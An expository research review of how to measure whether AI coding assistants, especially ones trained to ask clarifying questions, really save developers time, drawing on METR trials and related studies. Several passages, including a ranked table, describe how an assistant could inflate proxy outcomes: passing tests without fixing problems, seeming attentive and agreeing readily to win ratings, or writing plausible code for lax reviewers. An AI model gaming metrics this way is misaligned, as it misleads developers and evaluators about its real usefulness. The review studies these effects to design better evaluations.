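To find out how much unit tests miss, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 real programming issues with tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change or ask for more work, without knowing where it came from.

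Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The benchmark's scores still averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than these adjusted rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

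Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long. Others broke other code in the project, and some did not properly fix the reported problem even though they passed every test. An assistant could avoid some of these failures by asking questions, but others, as in the jsdom example, require reading the project's code more closely.

The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer would normally ask for corrections. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may produce a quite different share of unacceptable code.

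When comparing two assistants, the size of the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers matters less than whether it differs between them. If half of each assistant's passing code is unacceptable, tests still show which assistant is better. Tests mislead if training raises the pass rate without raising acceptance. METR's study provides weak evidence of this. As newer models came out, benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance. But that difference was significant only at the 10% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. Nobody has made the same comparison for collaborative training.

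Merging a change does not prove that it is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that coding agents claimed would make software faster. Only 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement, and nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the original code, so they could not have shown that the change worked. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests, although many introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, often while removing old ones.

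Reviewers may not have looked closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen for all types of pull request, with or without signs of AI. A trial that relies on a project's usual reviewers should therefore check how carefully those reviewers read the code, or pay independent reviewers to read it again.

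### The belief gap in METR's trial

Asking developers how much time they saved takes much less work than measuring it, but in METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Becker and colleagues report that developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

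If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who believes that AI saved her 20% must think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The mistake is in this imagined time, because developers' reports of how long they had worked agreed well with their screen recordings. Those reported times also showed the slowdown, even though the developers believed AI had sped them up. Researchers can therefore trust a developer's record of her hours more than her estimate of how much time an assistant saved her.

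There are several possible explanations:

- **Expectation.** The estimates before and after the trial differ by only four points, as if weeks of experience had barely changed developers' minds. Experts in economics and machine learning, who did none of the tasks, predicted even larger savings of 39% and 38%, so people can be too optimistic without having used the tools on the work in question. This fits the data well, but nobody tested it by varying what developers expected.
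- **Less effort.** Work that feels easier may seem faster. Some developers said that AI made the work less tiring, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it. But the researchers did not measure effort, so they could not test whether it distorted the estimates.
- **Waiting.** Developers may forget time they spent waiting for the assistant, especially if they were reading something else. The recordings partly test this explanation. Waiting took about 4% of developers' time with AI, and removing it would cut 119 minutes to about 114. Forgetting every minute of it would therefore explain only about 5 of the 39 points between belief and measurement. Developers also spent somewhat more time idle with AI, but it is unclear whether they left that out of their estimates.

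A later trial could test how expectation affects developers' estimates by telling a random half of them about this result before asking how much time they saved. Those told might give lower estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI, its own staff, who were likely to know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for the usual optimism or overcorrected, or their work may have been different.

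Answers in the survey also depended on the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. People may use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard that nobody particularly needs. AI saves them many hours compared with building it by hand, but the dashboard isn't worth that much time. Listing tasks before randomization, as in METR's first trial, prevents access to AI from changing which tasks are measured.

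METR's first trial is the only study it knows of that compares developers' estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The measured gap between estimates and results therefore comes from 16 developers using tools from early 2025. The trial is strong evidence that such estimates can be badly wrong, but researchers can't correct other surveys by subtracting the gap it found.

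### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If developers overestimate every assistant by the same amount, a comparison between two assistants can still be right. Let $B_a$ be the time that assistant $a$ really saves and $R_a$ the saving that a developer reports. Write

$$R_a = B_a + e + \ell_a$$

where $e$ is general optimism about AI and $\ell_a$ is the extra credit the developer gives an assistant because she likes how it behaves. The reported difference between the collaboratively trained assistant $C$ and the single-turn one $S$ is

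$$R_C - R_S = (B_C - B_S) + (\ell_C - \ell_S)$$

Comparing developers' estimates for $C$ and $S$ cancels out optimism that applies equally to both, but not the bias from liking one more than the other. Suppose $C$ saves three minutes less than $S$, but its questions make it seem so attentive that developers credit it with an extra eight minutes. They will then report that $C$ saves five minutes more than $S$. Recruiting more developers would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

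Developers may also underestimate their working time proportionally. If they overlook a third of it with either assistant, the better assistant will still come out ahead, but a real difference of twelve minutes will appear to be eight.

None of METR's studies tests whether an assistant's attentive behaviour distorts developers' estimates of time saved. There is reason to expect it here, because CollabLLM's reward included a score for being engaging, so training can strengthen the trait that might mislead developers. More of the writers in Wu and colleagues' study found the trained model highly engaging, but the share who rated their document at least "good" was barely higher.

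Researchers could measure this liking in a laboratory study by adding a third assistant that asks the same questions as $C$ but has $S$ write the code without seeing the answers. Any extra saving that participants report over $S$ alone could not come from better code. The method deliberately wastes people's time, so it suits paid participants better than developers with deadlines.

Reviewers have biases too, but some should cancel out when comparing two assistants. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked survey respondents how willing they would be to accept human and AI-generated changes that had passed automated checks, without asking for more explanation. For refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's change and 21 were more willing. This bias would distort a comparison of AI with no AI, but it should affect two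 assistants about equally if reviewers know that both sets of changes came from AI. A preference for short code would still bias the comparison if one assistant writes longer programs.

### When activity grows faster than results

Counting what developers produce avoids relying on their opinions, but the counts can also mislead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth reflects changes that affected everyone. In a more cautious estimate that compares developers with colleagues in the same month, AI is associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so even this figure could partly reflect other changes in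 how they worked.

The increase seems real. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split their work into smaller pieces, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose. Still, the researchers say their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Developers reversed merged changes at a steady rate, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that rate could miss security faults or code that is hard to maintain. If this company compared two assistants by counting merged pull requests, it would give no credit to one whose questions saved reviewers work.

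Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured activity and results for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier. These are the estimated levels after adoption of autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent, as multiples of the level before:

| Measure | Multiple |
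|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. These figures combine separate estimates for each generation of tools, so they don't describe a single group of developers who adopted all of them. The study was also observational, although the same method found no lasting rise in commits after developers bought a GitHub subscription without AI features. In four app marketplaces, the number of new applications rose, but their total use did not.

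Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. To see what this implies, let $X$ be the output of one stage and $H$ the human effort at the next, both starting at 1. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the output of the next stage is

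$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling $X$ while $H$ stays the same raises $Y$ by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. An assistant that helped a reviewer finish sooner could therefore help more than one that wrote code faster. The four questions about the web shop helped both parties in this way by preventing a second review, but a count of lines or commits would not show this benefit.

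### Which proxy outcomes are easiest to inflate

A proxy outcome is most likely to mislead when an assistant can raise it without helping anyone. This ranking starts with the proxies that are easiest to inflate. Nobody has tested the order directly, so it is a judgement based on the evidence above and the live tests described earlier.

| Proxy outcome | How an assistant could raise it without helping |
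|---|---|
| 1. Lines of code | Write longer code that does the same thing |
| 2. Commits and pull requests | Split the same work into more pieces |
| 3. Star ratings and estimated time savings | Seem attentive and agree readily |
| 4. Share of edits kept | Edit only when the change is easy |
| 5. Merged pull requests | Write plausible code for reviewers who barely read it |
| 6. Hidden tests passed | Get the tested behaviour right and neglect the rest |
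| 7. Approval by careful, masked reviewers | Take up the developer's time with endless questions |
| 8. Recorded time to such approval, on tasks fixed in advance | Leave faults that appear only months later |

The order can change with the setting. For example, merged pull requests are harder to inflate than the table suggests in a project with strict reviewers. Hidden tests call for particular caution in a trial of collaborative training, because the assistant was rewarded for passing tests. A higher pass rate with real programmers would be good evidence for premises 1 and 2, but much weaker evidence for premise 3, since training could have improved the tested behaviour and nothing else.

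Outcomes that are harder to inflate tend to need more data. For agents that work alongside the developer, Demirer and colleagues' estimate for lines of code is about 39 times its standard error, compared with about 8 times for releases. A small trial might easily detect a change in lines of code and miss a real change in finished work. Researchers can use quick measures such as lines of code to spot problems early, such as an assistant that suddenly stops editing, but they should size the trial for the outcome that developers care about.

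## Novelty and adaptation over weeks of use

The laboratory studies described earlier lasted a few hours at most, and GitHub's live tests no more than two weeks. They measured how much an assistant helps people who have just started using it. Premise 5 is that the gain lasts once people adapt. To test it, researchers have to follow developers for weeks and find out why the gain changes.

### Four kinds of change

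Four things can make a measured gain rise or fall during a trial. The first is novelty, which leads people to try harder with a new tool, or put up with more from it, until their interest fades. The second is learning, as people become more skilled with the tool and, for example, learn which tasks to hand over. The third is adaptation, in which people change how they write requests in response to the assistant's behavior. The fourth is model updates, which change the assistant itself.

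| Cause | Typical curve of the gain | Design feature that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Starts high and sinks to a lower level | Rename both assistants halfway through for a random half of developers. If the gain revives only for them, novelty caused it. |
| Learning | Starts low, climbs and levels off | Give a random half of developers practice before the trial. They should start further up the curve. |
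| Adaptation | Drifts as people's messages change | Swap the assistants at the end and see whether the new habits stay with the person. |
| Model updates | Jumps on one date for everyone | Freeze both models, or have developers start in randomly chosen weeks. |

How a gain changes over weeks is rarely enough to identify the cause. Novelty and adaptation can both shrink a gain, and fading novelty can offset growing skill so that the gain looks constant. In a comparison of two assistants, excitement about having a new tool cancels out if both groups get theirs on the same day. Novelty still affects the comparison if people enjoy one assistant's questions at first and tire of them later.

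Random start dates help separate the effects of experience from those of model updates. A developer who starts in week $s$ has used the assistant for $k = t - s$ weeks by calendar week $t$. If everyone starts in the same week, $k$ and $t$ increase together and no analysis can separate their effects. When start dates differ, some developers are in their first week and others in their sixth while all of them use the same version of the model. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use such differences among 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Those firms chose when to adopt, so the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Assigning start dates at random removes the need for that assumption.

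### When the same question comes every day

A simulated developer usually stays the same throughout training and remembers nothing from earlier conversations. Suppose an assistant asks in every conversation whether the program must still read old data files. The simulated developer answers as fully the fiftieth time as the first, and the assistant earns just as much reward for asking. A programmer asked this every day may start to put the answer in her first message or stop reading the question.

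These two reactions can produce the same curve. In an invented example, a developer uses both assistants for six weeks, with each task randomly assigned to one of them. If her first message says whether old files matter, 80% of the programs are right with either assistant. If she leaves that out, the single-turn model guesses, and 40% of its programs are right. The collaboratively trained assistant asks her, and 70% of its programs are right if she answers. If she ignores the question, it guesses too, and 40% are right.

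| Week | Fuller requests: detail stated first (%) | Success, trained / single-turn (%) | Ignored questions: share still answered (%) | Success, trained / single-turn (%) | Gain in both cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 71 / 44 | 90 | 67 / 40 | 27 |
| 2 | 20 | 72 / 48 | 80 | 64 / 40 | 24 |
| 3 | 40 | 74 / 56 | 60 | 58 / 40 | 18 |
| 4 | 60 | 76 / 64 | 40 | 52 / 40 | 12 |
| 5 | 70 | 77 / 68 | 30 | 49 / 40 | 9 |
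| 6 | 80 | 78 / 72 | 20 | 46 / 40 | 6 |

The developer who writes fuller requests is better off in week six than in week one, whichever assistant she uses. The gain over the single-turn model shrinks only because that model now gets the detail too. The developer who ignores questions has lost most of the benefit and is still interrupted. If an interruption is as bad as losing 7 points of success, the value used earlier for a question, asking her questions is no longer worthwhile by week six. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by counting how many first messages contain the detail and how many questions get a real answer.

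If the assistant's questions taught the developer to write fuller requests, collaborative training deserves some credit, but a checklist might have taught her the same thing sooner. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), developers tended to leave constraints, special cases and context out of their prompts, which are the details a good question would ask about. After an hour with an automated tutor, their prompts scored 13.7% higher. The language model that scored the prompts was set up the same way as the tutor's own evaluator, so developers may partly have learned what that evaluator rewards. Still, the result suggests adding a trial arm in which developers use the single-turn model with a short checklist of details to include.

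Researchers could also train assistants with a simulator that remembers earlier conversations and reacts to repetition. They would first have to measure how real developers react to it, since existing logs come from assistants that rarely asked questions.

### Carryover and how to limit it

The fuller requests in the table are an example of carryover. Let $\tau$ be the difference between using only the collaboratively trained assistant $C$ and using only the single-turn model $S$. Let $\kappa_S$ be the change in results with $S$ that comes from also using $C$, and $\kappa_C$ the change in results with $C$ that comes from also using $S$. A trial that switches assistants by task or conversation then measures

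$$\tau + \kappa_C - \kappa_S$$

In week six, a developer who had used only $C$ would succeed on 78% of tasks if her requests had changed as quickly as they did in the trial. A developer who had used only $S$ would still succeed on 44% if her requests had not changed. The true gain $\tau$ is therefore 34 points. But developers in the trial use both assistants, and their changed habits raise their success with $S$ by $\kappa_S = 28$ points, so the trial measures a gain of only 6 points. Assigning tasks at random doesn't remove this bias, because each developer brings the same habits to both arms.

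The true gain would be smaller if people also learned from wrong guesses to write fuller requests. If users of $S$ alone stated the detail in 40% of their requests by week six, they would succeed on 56% of tasks and $\tau$ would be 22 points.

Carryover can also favour the trained assistant. A developer who gets questions on only half her tasks may tire of them more slowly than one who gets them on every task, which makes $\kappa_C$ positive.

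There are four main remedies:

- **Longer blocks.** Each developer uses one assistant for several weeks before switching, and the researchers leave out the first week of each block. Habits then have time to settle, but there are fewer switches to compare.
- **A washout period.** Between blocks, developers go back to the assistant they had before the trial, and the researchers don't count the results. The term comes from drug trials, where the first drug has to leave the body before the second is tested. Irritation with questions may wear off in this time. A useful habit may not, because nobody has a reason to give it up.
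- **Developer-level assignment.** Each developer uses only one assistant, as suggested earlier for live tests. METR lists this design among its options for future studies.
- **A final swap.** After six weeks of developer-level assignment, a random half of each group changes to the other assistant, while the rest stay put to show what else changed in those weeks.

The swap is especially useful for distinguishing between two ways developers might have adapted. With the invented numbers, developers who move from $C$ to $S$ succeed on 72% of tasks if they have learned to write fuller requests, but only 40% if they have merely stopped reading questions.

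Developer-level assignment with a final swap is probably the best design for testing premise 5. Task-level assignment needs fewer people and can still show the gain in the first few days, before habits change much.

### The dispute over experience in METR's trial

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, AI slowed experienced developers down. The best-known disagreement about learning is over whether their inexperience with the tools contributed to this. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, the editor most of them used in the trial, and the researchers gave them basic training in it. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, suspects that people need much longer than most expect to get a substantial benefit from such tools. If he is right, inexperience explains part of the slowdown.

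Becker and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, they left out up to the first eight issues that each developer did with AI, and the slowdown stayed about the same. This check is weaker than it sounds because developers completed only 8.5 such issues on average, so leaving out eight removes much of the data, including every developer who did eight or fewer.

They also grouped issues by how many hours the developer had used Cursor, including before the trial, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that person was faster with AI. Willison cites this result in support of his view. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, corrected an earlier answer and reported more than 100 hours of experience. Including both developers changes the estimate for people with more than 50 hours from about 25% faster to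 roughly no difference.

The evidence therefore counts against rapid learning in the first few dozen hours, but it can't show what happens after several hundred. The jsdom maintainer, who had little experience with agents before the trial, thought the short training was enough. Someone who agrees with Willison could reply that a beginner can't easily judge what he hasn't learned.

Even a clear upward trend would have been hard to interpret, because experience was not randomly assigned. Developers who benefit from a tool early on are more likely to keep using it, so experienced users could do better than others even if they learned nothing from practice. Becker and colleagues add that developers may lose some of their skill at working without AI. AI would then appear to save more time only because they had become slower without it.

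METR's follow-up included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Learning may explain this, but the tools had also changed, and agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. The new recruits, who worked in the same period, took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and some of the new recruits' projects were smaller and less mature.

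General skill with AI should matter less in a comparison of two assistants, because it helps both groups. The dispute is still relevant if people take longer to learn to work with an assistant that asks questions, because a short trial would then underestimate the benefit of collaborative training.

### What longer studies have found

None of the longer studies compares an assistant trained to ask questions with one that wasn't, but they show how much else changes over several months.

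Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The engineers used AI about as often as before, which is evidence against a general loss of interest. However, the second survey excluded people who weren't using AI at the time. This removed only four respondents, but others who had given up AI may not have replied.

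Over the same six months, 82% of the engineers changed their combination of tools, and the average number of tools rose from 1.9 to 2.9. An engineer who has used AI for a year may therefore be in her first week with a particular assistant. The share who named maintainability as their main concern about AI rose from 3% to 19%. A two-week trial could miss a problem that engineers start to worry about only after months.

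Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of logs from 800 developers who used JetBrains editors. Half had adopted the company's AI assistant and half had never used it. Each month, the average number of characters typed rose by 587 among AI users and 75 among the others, while deletions rose by 102 among AI users and 7.6 among the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the researchers don't claim that AI caused the difference.

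The study also couldn't detect whether the novelty wore off. It counted people as AI users only if they had used the assistant every month from April to October 2024, which left out anyone who had lost interest by then. The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's trend, which cannot show a burst of activity that fades after a few weeks.

A study summarized in *Agentic Much?* (2026) hints at a novelty effect in projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up in the first two months, while code complexity and warnings from automatic checkers increased over time. If the speed-up faded, the novelty may have worn off, or the code may have become harder to change. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by moving some developers to a fresh project with the same assistant. Their speed should recover if the old code was the problem, but not if they had lost interest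 in the assistant.

### The case for short trials

Companies replace models within months, as GitHub did with Copilot, so a long trial may produce a precise result about an assistant that is no longer in use. Short trials also give developers less time to drop out or switch tools. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, because participants might follow the rules more closely.

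This argument is strong when a company is choosing between products, but weaker when researchers are testing whether collaborative training helps. People's reactions to repeated questions probably change more slowly than models do, so a result from two slightly outdated models could still apply to their successors. Researchers can therefore freeze both models for six weeks if developers are willing to use them for that long.

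A shorter trial can give developers more experience with an assistant if they use it more often. Suppose an assistant asks three questions per task. A developer who gives it four tasks a week answers 72 questions in six weeks, while one who gives it four tasks every working day answers 120 in two weeks. The two-week trial is long enough if adaptation depends on the number of questions, but too short if it depends on the number of days, as boredom might.

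A more reliable approach is to run overlapping groups. Every two months, researchers train a new pair of assistants by the same two methods and give them to a new group of developers for six weeks. They compare the gain in each week of use across groups. If the gain shrinks similarly with each new pair, the pattern probably comes from how people respond to questions rather than from the particular models. Researchers need to report these weekly results as well as the average. In the invented example, the average gain is 16 points, which is far below the gain in the first week and far above the gain in the last.

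## Selection of tasks and developers

Developers choose whether to join a field trial and which of their tasks to submit. If these choices depend on how much they expect an assistant to help, the trial's result can be misleading even when the assignment is random.

Selection into an experiment happens before random assignment. The submitted tasks are still divided at random, so the estimate is sound for those tasks, but they may differ from developers' ordinary work. Selection after assignment happens when people abandon or fail to report some tasks because of the condition they are in. The two arms then contain different kinds of task, and the estimate can be wrong even for the tasks that entered the experiment. The star ratings on OpenHands had this weakness because users decided whether to rate a session after seeing the agent's work.

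### Six tasks and three answers

Suppose a developer has these six tasks, with invented times:

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Change in time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash in familiar code | 60 | 66 | +10 |
| Speed up a database query | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Add a menu option | 60 | 54 | −10 |
| Update the installation guide | 50 | 40 | −20 |
| Write tests for an old module | 150 | 75 | −50 |
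| Convert a script to another language | 200 | 60 | −70 |
| All six | 600 | 375 | −37.5 |

A large trial with tasks like these would find that AI cuts total time by 37.5% if developers submitted and finished all of them. If they held back the last two because they didn't want to do them by hand, the remaining four would take 240 minutes with AI and 250 without. The trial would then find a 4% reduction, which is correct for those four tasks but far too small for the whole list.

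If developers submit all six tasks but abandon the last two whenever AI is forbidden, finished tasks take an average of 62.5 minutes in both arms. AI then appears to make no difference, although it does make one both across all six tasks and across the first four. Comparing tasks with similar forecasts, as METR does, can reduce this error but can't remove it here, because nobody finished a long task without AI.

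### METR's second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which both kinds of selection occurred. The trial began in August 2025 as a follow-up to METR's first, with more developers and newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As in the first trial, each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

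As agents spread, more developers told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for this reason. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. This is a share of developers, so it doesn't measure how much work was missing. One developer admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

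METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concludes from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection and that lower pay probably contributed. Pay and tools changed together, so the trial itself can't separate their effects. A later study could randomize the pay it offers each invited developer and check whether the estimated effect of AI depends on the amount.

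Selection continued after assignment, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Timing was also unreliable when developers did other work while an agent was running. AI would look slower than it was if they counted the agent's whole running time, and faster if they forgot the minutes they spent checking on it. METR considers these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

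### What the estimates say

In the following table, a minus sign means that developers took less time when they could use AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Returning developers, follow-up | −18 | −38 to +9 |
| New developers, follow-up | −4 | −15 to +9 |

METR's report calls the second result "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown, so the sign is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. This may be a misreading of the minus sign, since the estimate moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

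The size of the estimate also depends on how researchers average the tasks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyses the returning developers' data and gets −18% from a regression on log time but −25% from comparing total times. The regression gives each task's proportional change equal weight, while comparing totals gives long tasks more weight. For the six invented tasks, the two methods give −30% and −37.5%. Lijo counts nine returning developers, whereas METR counts ten, and draws no further conclusion from so small a group.

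Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so the data would be inconclusive even without selection. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than estimated, because the study is missing the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks on which developers expected it to help most. It therefore treats the data as very weak evidence about how much AI's effect has grown since early 2025. It adds that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

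### Do developers know which tasks AI will shorten?

METR's reasoning assumes that developers withhold the tasks AI would help with most. But they can only withhold the tasks they expect it to help with, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong. If developers can't tell which tasks AI would help with most, the tasks they withhold are much like the ones they submit, and leaving them out changes the average very little.

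An outside reanalysis of the follow-up's public data estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers made these predictions before assignment, so they seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. However, the analyst tried several ways of dividing the tasks, leaned towards one that produced a larger difference, and gave no margins of error. Estimates for individual developers also varied, and the largest reduction was 25%.

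The analyst then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the ones that gained most, which raised the overall reduction to about 20%. This illustrates how much selection could matter, but the submitted tasks can't show the true reduction, because it also depends on tasks that nobody submitted. Suppose the missing tasks would have taken up a fifth of developers' time without AI. If AI shortens them by 12%, the overall reduction rises from 6% to about 7%. If it shortens them by 90%, as the developer who compared two hours with 20 believed, the overall reduction rises to about 23%.

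Even among submitted tasks, the share that AI shortened is uncertain. Lijo calculates that the data from METR's first trial are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues.

### METR's redesign

METR is considering several other methods, some of which replace one kind of selection with another. If each developer uses AI for every task or for none, nobody has a reason to hold back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI have even more reason to decline to take part.

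Giving every developer the same task prevents them from choosing their own. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, but results from a single task are weak evidence about other work. An assistant also has little to ask about when the goal is a shorter running time, so a test of collaborative training would need a vaguer task.

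Records of ordinary work can have the opposite bias from METR's follow-up, because they may include only the tasks that people chose to give to AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of METR's technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR regards these estimates as a soft upper bound on the actual benefit.

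### What a second assistant doesn't fix

In a trial with an active comparator, developers have an assistant for every task, so refusal to work without AI no longer affects selection. Developers may still submit only well-specified issues, because these are easier to describe and forecast. An assistant's questions don't help on such issues and may waste time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of developers' tasks are vague. Compared with the single-turn model, the collaboratively trained assistant saves 12 minutes on each vague task and wastes one minute on each clear one. Over all tasks, it saves an average of

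$$0.2 \times 12 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6 \text{ minutes}$$

If developers submit only clear tasks, the trial will show that the assistant wastes a minute per task. That result is correct for clear tasks, but the assistant saves time across developers' work as a whole.

The developers who take part may also differ from those who decline. Developers attached to their usual agent may not want to give it up for weeks, and those who dislike interruptions may decline if the invitation mentions questions. Researchers should describe the trial neutrally, record everyone they invite, and ask those who decline for their reasons and a few examples of recent tasks.

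### Sampling by vagueness

Researchers can take most of the choice of tasks away from developers:

1. They define in advance which tasks are eligible, such as every code change that a developer expects to take between 20 minutes and four hours.
2. They record every eligible task, using the project's issue list and code history to catch any that developers forget to mention. Developers give a reason for each task they want to leave out.
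3. Before assignment, two raters count the decisions that the description and the project's files leave open. A task with two or more open decisions might count as vague.
4. They draw tasks at random from the vague and clear groups, then randomly assign the assistants within each group.

The raters need task descriptions that neither assistant has influenced. If each developer uses one assistant for weeks, those with the trained assistant may learn from its questions to write fuller requests, which would move their tasks from the vague group to the clear one. Raters can avoid this by using descriptions written before the trial or, for later tasks, another person's original report.

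The record shows whether withheld tasks were vaguer or larger than submitted ones, though not how the assistants would have performed on them. It also gives $p$, the share of eligible tasks that are vague. If $\tau_v$ and $\tau_c$ are the effects on vague and clear tasks, the effect on ordinary work is

$$\tau = p\,\tau_v + (1-p)\,\tau_c$$

### Representative sampling or extra vague tasks

In a representative sample, vague tasks are as common as they are in developers' work. If that share is a fifth, most of the data comes from tasks on which questions can't help. Researchers can instead draw half the sample from vague tasks and use the formula to restore the true proportions. With the same total number of tasks and equally variable times in both groups, the confidence intervals change as follows:

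| Effect estimated | Width with half vague tasks, relative to a representative sample (%) |
|---|---|
| On vague tasks | 63 |
| On clear tasks | 126 |
| On all tasks, in their true proportions | 117 |

Oversampling therefore gives a much better estimate for vague tasks and a slightly worse one overall. The overall estimate is no worse if times vary twice as much among vague tasks as among clear ones.

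Representative sampling has the advantage that researchers can calculate the overall average without knowing $p$. If researchers who oversample vague tasks believe that 20% of tasks are vague when the true share is 10%, they will report a saving of 1.6 minutes instead of 0.3. If they forget to reweight the results, they will report 5.5 minutes. Oversampling also means that developers face more questions than they would in normal work, and they may tire of them sooner.

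A company deciding whether to release an assistant mainly needs to know the average effect on its own developers, so a representative sample works well. Oversampling unclear tasks is better for testing whether collaborative training works, if the record of eligible tasks is reliable. Researchers should still include plenty of clear tasks to measure how much needless questions hinder developers.

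## A trial worked out with numbers

The experiments described so far can be run in stages as one programme, using the results of each stage to decide whether the next is worth paying for. The example below uses invented thresholds and expected effects, but its estimate of how much task times vary comes from METR's first trial.

### Three stages

The main comparison is between the collaboratively trained assistant and the same base model given equal single-turn training. The researchers train each version five times and keep all ten copies, so that one lucky run can't decide the result.

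| | Stage one: simulation | Stage two: laboratory | Stage three: field trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Base model, prompted base model, single-turn training, collaborative training | Single-turn and collaborative training | Single-turn and collaborative training, both masked |
| Unit of assignment | Simulated conversation | Task, with each person using both assistants | Issue |
| Size | Five copies per training method | 120 programmers, two tasks each | 200 developers, 15 issues each |
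| Main outcome | Share of programs that pass hidden tests | Program passes all hidden tests within 45 minutes | Developer's working time until a reviewer accepts the code |
| Stop if | Collaborative training leads single-turn training by less than 3 points | It leads by less than 5 points | Halfway through, developers are no faster with it on vague issues |

In stage one, the researchers first run the simulator through the replay test that Kim and colleagues used, with sessions from developers who were not in its training data. If it favours the agent that avoids what the developers objected to no more often than chance, they rebuild it before training any assistants. They then test the trained assistants with simulators that were not used in training, including one that ignores half of all questions. Unlike Suh and colleagues, they vary the training method rather than the simulator.

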